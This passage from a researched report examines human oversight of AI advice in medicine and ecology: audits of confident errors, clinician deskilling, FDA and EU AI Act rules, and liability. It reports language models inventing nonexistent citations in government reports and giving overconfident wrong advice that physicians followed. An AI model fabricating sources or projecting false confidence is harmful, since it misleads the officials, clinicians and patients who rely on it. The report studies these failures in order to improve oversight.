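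Other rules use AI to add scrutiny instead of removing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one that ScreenTrustCAD tested. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had found anything. This keeps the human and AI judgments independent but saves no reading time.

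### Confident errors and random audits

A deferral rule sends reviewers only the cases where the system's confidence is low, so it can't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. In the invented test of 1,000 photographs, even the strictest rule leaves 12 wrong names unreviewed.

The Spanish AITIC trial gives a medical example of such errors. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, it applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, the AI cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 228 of them and standard reading found 198.

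The AI strategy was better overall, but it missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. The AI had scored 11 of these as low risk, so no radiologist in that strategy looked at the scans. The researchers know about the 11 only because radiologists also read every scan in the usual way. A clinic that used the AI strategy alone would have learned of them later, from symptoms or another screening.

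Experts in the British Bat Survey similarly concentrate on uncertain calls and on rare or difficult species. Rare species are worth checking even when the software is confident, because their base rates are low. This check catches common bats that the software labels as rare species, but misses rare bats that it confidently labels as common pipistrelles.

Ammar and colleagues describe no random check of the calls that the software confidently assigns to common species. Two other features of the survey could make errors in these identifications harder to discover. Verified calls go back into the software's training data, so it presumably improves most on calls that it already found doubtful. The survey also stores audio selectively to save resources, and if it discards the recordings behind confident identifications, nobody can check them later.

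A random audit would fill this gap. An expert would label a random sample of the confident calls without seeing the software's labels. If the expert disagreed with 6 of the software's labels out of 300, the error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 4.3%. In a survey with 50,000 confident calls, that would mean about 1,000 wrong labels. If the expert found no errors in n calls, researchers could be about 95% sure that the error rate was below 3 / n, which is 1% for 300 calls.

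Audits of this size find frequent errors but often miss rare ones. If one in 1,000 calls labelled "common pipistrelle" is really from a rare species, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including such a mistake. The survey would need to check about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance. It could improve its chances without checking more calls by taking more of the sample from places where the rare species might live.

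Missed cancers are rarer still. If the reduced workload in the Spanish trial reflects the share of scans that the AI cleared, the AI cleared about 20,000, and the 11 known misses amount to about one in 1,800 cleared scans. At that rate, an audit of 1,000 cleared scans would probably find no missed cancers. Screening programs can instead use cancer registries, which record most missed cancers, but only years later.

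Hospitals could also record how often doctors overrule the AI, as Sánchez proposes. This is cheap, but the results are hard to interpret. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the invented example of an AI that recommends a drug. One doctor has little experience with the drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. Another accepts the recommendation, but accepts nearly all the AI's recommendations. Neither response shows whether the advice was good. An audit avoids this problem because an expert works out the right answer separately.

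### Loss of skill

Review also depends on reviewers keeping their skills. People who rely on AI every day may get less practice at finding things for themselves. If the reviewer in the opening example got worse and fixed 50% of wrong answers instead of 60%, review would fix 2.5 answers and spoil 2.85, doing more harm than good.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The study included only colonoscopies performed without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.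 Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop of 6 percentage points has a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI or go without it, so something other than AI that changed over those months could have caused the drop. It is unclear why each patient in the later group had a colonoscopy without AI. If doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the rest would fall even if no doctor had lost any skill. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

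The two groups of patients also differed, but one difference makes the result more convincing. The later group had a larger share of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for sex and age. However, the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

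A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
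| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterward than before. This design is stronger because the comparison was planned in advance and covered each doctor in all three periods. But the results don't rule out a modest loss, since the change in experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could plausibly be anywhere from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

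Both studies could also be right. The Polish team counted adenomas of any size, and the Norwegian team counted only larger polyps, so a loss confined to the smallest growths would show up only in the Polish figures. The Polish doctors also kept switching between procedures with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have been less watchful on days without AI because they had grown used to the help.

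AI may affect trainees differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. Nobody appears to have run a comparable study on ecologists who identify species.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that some loss of practice is acceptable if doctors put the attention they save to better use, such as inspecting parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They compare it to the use of calculators. In their view, it becomes unsafe when a hospital does not preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

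In a reply printed with that letter, the Polish team described its study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. The team also said earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If doctors in those trials had already lost some skill through using AI, they would have done worse than usual in the comparison group, where they worked without it.

van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it turned off. This costs something, because patients seen during those sessions go without any benefit the AI provides, though simulated cases would avoid that. A hospital that measured only performance with AI might not notice a loss of skill until the system failed.

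## Laws, official guidance and responsibility for errors

Laws on AI advice often depend on a person to catch its mistakes. In the United States, medical software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. Ecology has few rules written for AI, but agencies that use AI still have general duties, such as studying a project's environmental effects before approving it.

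### When US medical software escapes device rules

In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the Food and Drug Administration's current reading of that exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers which products the agency intends to regulate. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

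1. It does not analyze a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines or published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

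Under the first condition, software that reads mammograms or diagnoses atrial fibrillation from a heart tracing is a device. But once the diagnosis is in a report, a second program can use it to rank treatments and still qualify for the exemption. If a clinician had accepted a false reading from the first program, the second would rank treatments using the wrong diagnosis, even though its reasons for choosing a drug could all be sound given that diagnosis.

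Under the third condition, software that advises patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. A product's status also depends on its intended use, though a disclaimer like the one in OpenAI's terms doesn't necessarily settle the question.

The January 2026 revision relaxed the third condition. The FDA still considers software that gives one specific answer to be a device, but it no longer plans to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Two law firms describe the revision differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes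 a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. In August, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make the change permanent (AHA, 2026).

The old preference for lists of diagnoses had little experimental support. When radiologists saw GPT-4's five ranked diagnoses, many followed the top one. The new policy lets a program offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but an overconfident program will rate them that way too often.

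### What counts as being able to review the advice

For the fourth condition, the FDA (2026) recommends that developers explain in plain language who the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also alert the clinician to anything unusual in the patient's case, such as missing data.

The guidance names automation bias and describes errors of commission and omission. According to the guidance, the bias gets worse in emergencies because clinicians have too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. The guidance lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, and the description seems to fit the Epic Sepsis Model. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is also a device, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk may not be covered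 by the rules.

Software can also count as a medical device because it discloses too little. One example is a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies but doesn't provide the full studies or show which ones best match the patient.

Software built on a language model can qualify for the exemption. At a public session in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that such software may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. Deoras also said that the FDA has no specific recommendations for usability testing to demonstrate this, but may ask for test results if it has doubts.

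A developer can therefore qualify by giving clinicians the right information, without showing that clinicians who have it catch errors. There is reason to doubt that they will, since physicians in the CORA experiment often gave up a right answer when a passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

Requiring FDA review of all such software would also have drawbacks. The exemption covers simple, useful tools, such as drug interaction warnings, and FDA review doesn't guarantee a benefit, as computer-aided detection for mammography showed.

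### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper about devices that use systems such as language models. It is not even draft guidance, and it proposes no policy changes. As the law firm Covington (2026) explains, the paper's approach would assess risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

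Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the FDA might judge the risk of AI medical advice. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy would be low risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department would be high risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. Advice to patients could count as riskier because patients can't check it.

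The suggested tests cover several faults that researchers have found in language models. Developers would test whether a model recognizes emergencies, whether its answers change when a question is reworded, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. False confidence about disputed or outdated information would count as a safety failure, as would sending every patient to the emergency department.

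The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, strongly favors this, arguing that a pre-release study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The history of computer-aided detection supports that argument. But monitoring finds an error only after a patient has been exposed to it, and independent clinicians who review a small sample of outputs will probably miss rare errors.

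RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Nothing in the paper binds a developer today.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

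These duties do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they delay the high-risk rules for many systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
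| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | August 2, 2028 |

The first group includes software that prioritizes emergency calls or emergency patients. SAIG's timeline, written before the amendments became final, puts medical devices in the second group, a year later than originally planned. That date may not be settled, since SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists a new mechanism for relieving particular sectors of some duties.

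Once it applies, Article 14 will require developers to make it possible for users to be aware of automation bias, but it will not require hospitals to show that their doctors catch a given share of errors. Awareness may not help much, since in experiments neither general warnings nor a course on AI reliably kept people from following wrong advice. The parts of the article about authority could be more useful, because a nurse who can stop a faulty system may protect later patients even after missing its first mistake.

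Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. The act has no equivalent rule for medicine, and its list of high-risk uses does not include species classifiers.

### AI in US environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, such as dams and pipelines, before approving them. Courts call this taking a "hard look". The agency must make an informed decision, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option.

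The government wants AI to speed up environmental reviews, and in an April 2025 memorandum the president told agencies to make maximum use of technology in them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools that helps staff search past reviews and sort public comments. Researchers there also tested language models on questions about long environmental documents in *RAG vs. Long Context* (Phan, Acharya and colleagues, 2024). Many of the models did better on yes-or-no questions than on questions that required solving a problem, which suggests that more caution is needed when using them to predict a project's effects than to find a fact in a report.

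The act doesn't forbid agencies from using AI to draft their analyses. Since 2023 it has let a project's sponsor prepare the document if the agency independently evaluates it and takes responsibility for its contents. An agency would presumably have to review an AI draft at least as carefully. The 2023 amendments also require agencies to use reliable data and protect the scientific integrity of their analyses.

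A court would therefore probably examine what the agency did with the draft. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer substantially to agencies, as long as a review is reasonable and reasonably explained. An agency that corrected the draft and kept a record of its checks would have a strong defense. If staff had only signed the draft, opponents could argue that no expert had made the judgment the court was being asked to defer to.

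The success of a legal challenge could also depend on the type of error. If a review concluded that a road would not harm a rare frog and cited a study that doesn't exist, opponents could discover this in minutes, and a judge would need no training in ecology to see the problem. If the review instead relied on a species classifier that had labeled the frog's calls as those of a common relative, opponents might need the recordings and an expert to find the mistake. A judge who deferred to the agency on technical questions might never learn of it. Even a proven error might not change the outcome if the agency could show that it would have approved the road anyway.

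When a federal project might harm a listed species, the Endangered Species Act also requires agencies to use the "best scientific and commercial data available". AI labels can meet this standard, since they may be the only data for a remote site, but opponents have grounds to object if an agency relied on unchecked labels when it had better evidence.

Ecologists' own guidance is voluntary. In their 2026 roadmap in the *Journal of Applied Ecology*, Ammar and colleagues recommend performance thresholds, which are more specific than Article 14 because they give people a number to test, but no regulator enforces them.

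### Fabricated citations in official reports

Invented references have appeared in government health documents. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for it. That November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the plan contained at least four citations to research that did not exist. One listed a nursing researcher as an author of a paper she had never written.

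Deloitte accepted only partial responsibility for the errors. It said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, not to write the report. It agreed to correct the citations but stood by its recommendations. The recommendations may well be sound, but readers had less reason to trust them after learning that some of the evidence did not exist.

In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that a US federal report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government issued a corrected version.

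Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations. The citations appeared where the law required the department to provide evidence. Nonexistent citations are a common sign of language-model use, though people can invent them too.

None of the organizations that published these documents caught the errors first. A fabricated citation is one of the easiest AI errors to find, because anyone can look it up. Officials would have found the problem if they had opened every source, so it is fair to hold them and their contractors responsible. Many errors in medical and ecological advice are much harder to find.

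### Blaming the reviewer

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often take the blame for failures of automated systems that they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology rather than people. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators faulted the operators, who thought an open valve was closed because of a misleading light on the control panel.

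In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. Requiring it can then do harm by making a faulty system seem safe enough to use and shifting responsibility away from those who chose the system.

If a hospital asks one doctor to approve 300 AI outputs in an eight-hour shift, the doctor has 96 seconds for each. If 2% are wrong and the doctor catches half of the errors, the doctor will sign three wrong outputs a day. In court, any one of them might look like carelessness by the doctor, but the hospital made such errors almost inevitable when it set the workload.

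The FDA's exemption could have a similar effect. A developer avoids device rules partly because clinicians can review its software's reasoning. If a mistake in the software's advice then harms a patient, the developer can point to the same feature and argue that the clinician should have noticed the mistake.

The AMA wants the law to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, and says that worries about liability make doctors hesitate to use AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. These groups have an obvious interest in moving responsibility away from their members, but the Epic Sepsis Model supports their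 argument, because no doctor could have discovered its error rates at the bedside.

The usual reply is that someone must be answerable. A patient can't question or sue software, and without a named person the developer, hospital and doctor could blame one another. A doctor who faced no consequences might also approve advice without reading it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* uses this kind of argument to defend a right to human review.

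That reply is a good reason to make people responsible, but not to place all the responsibility on the last person to see the output. A doctor should answer for an error that a competent colleague with the same time and information would have caught. The hospital should answer for the workload and for testing the system on its own patients, and the developer for the accuracy it promised. Green similarly wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to provide evidence that people can oversee it. This would delay some useful systems because the evidence is expensive to collect, but it would put the burden on the agencies, which can decide not to use the system.

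The AMA has similarly proposed that health insurers disclose how their AI tools work and whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision, and that the tools be audited regularly. Audits are more important than disclosure because, in a dispute like the one over nursing-home coverage, a physician's signature on a denial would not show whether the physician had time to question the program's estimate.

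### Medicine and ecology compared

| | Medicine | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Regulators review many image readers and urgent alarms, but some decision support is exempt | Species classifiers and language models generally need no approval, though a machine or poison they control may |
| Error reporting | US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused | Duties usually concern the harm, such as a dead eagle at a wind farm, rather than a wrong AI output |
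| Liability | An injured patient can sue a clinician, hospital or manufacturer | Opponents can challenge an agency's decision, but a harmed species has no claim of its own |

Both fields have large gaps in error reporting. Exempt medical software falls outside the device reporting rules, so its errors may go uncounted across hospitals. In ecology, nobody would report a false record of a rabbit as an injury, even if it led a park to cancel work that the lynx needs. An agency could require contractors to keep the original photographs and publish the results of random audits, which would at least let others find such mistakes.

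The gap in liability for ecological harm is harder to close. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products sold after December 9, 2026. It compensates people for death, injury and damaged property, which usually excludes the loss of a wild population because of a bad map. A court can order an agency to redo its analysis, but that helps little if a road has already been built through the habitat.

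In both fields, important duties depend on people being able to review AI advice well. The FDA's fourth condition depends on clinicians' ability to do this, Article 14 on that of the people who oversee high-risk systems, and US environmental law on that of agency staff who evaluate someone else's draft. Experiments give good reason to question whether clinicians can do it, while hardly anyone has tested professional ecologists. Before granting an exemption, the FDA could ask a developer to plant errors in its software's advice and measure how many clinicians catch in the time they would normally have, and how much correct advice they reject. Environmental agencies could do the same with draft reviews, using errors that a reader can find only by knowing the site.
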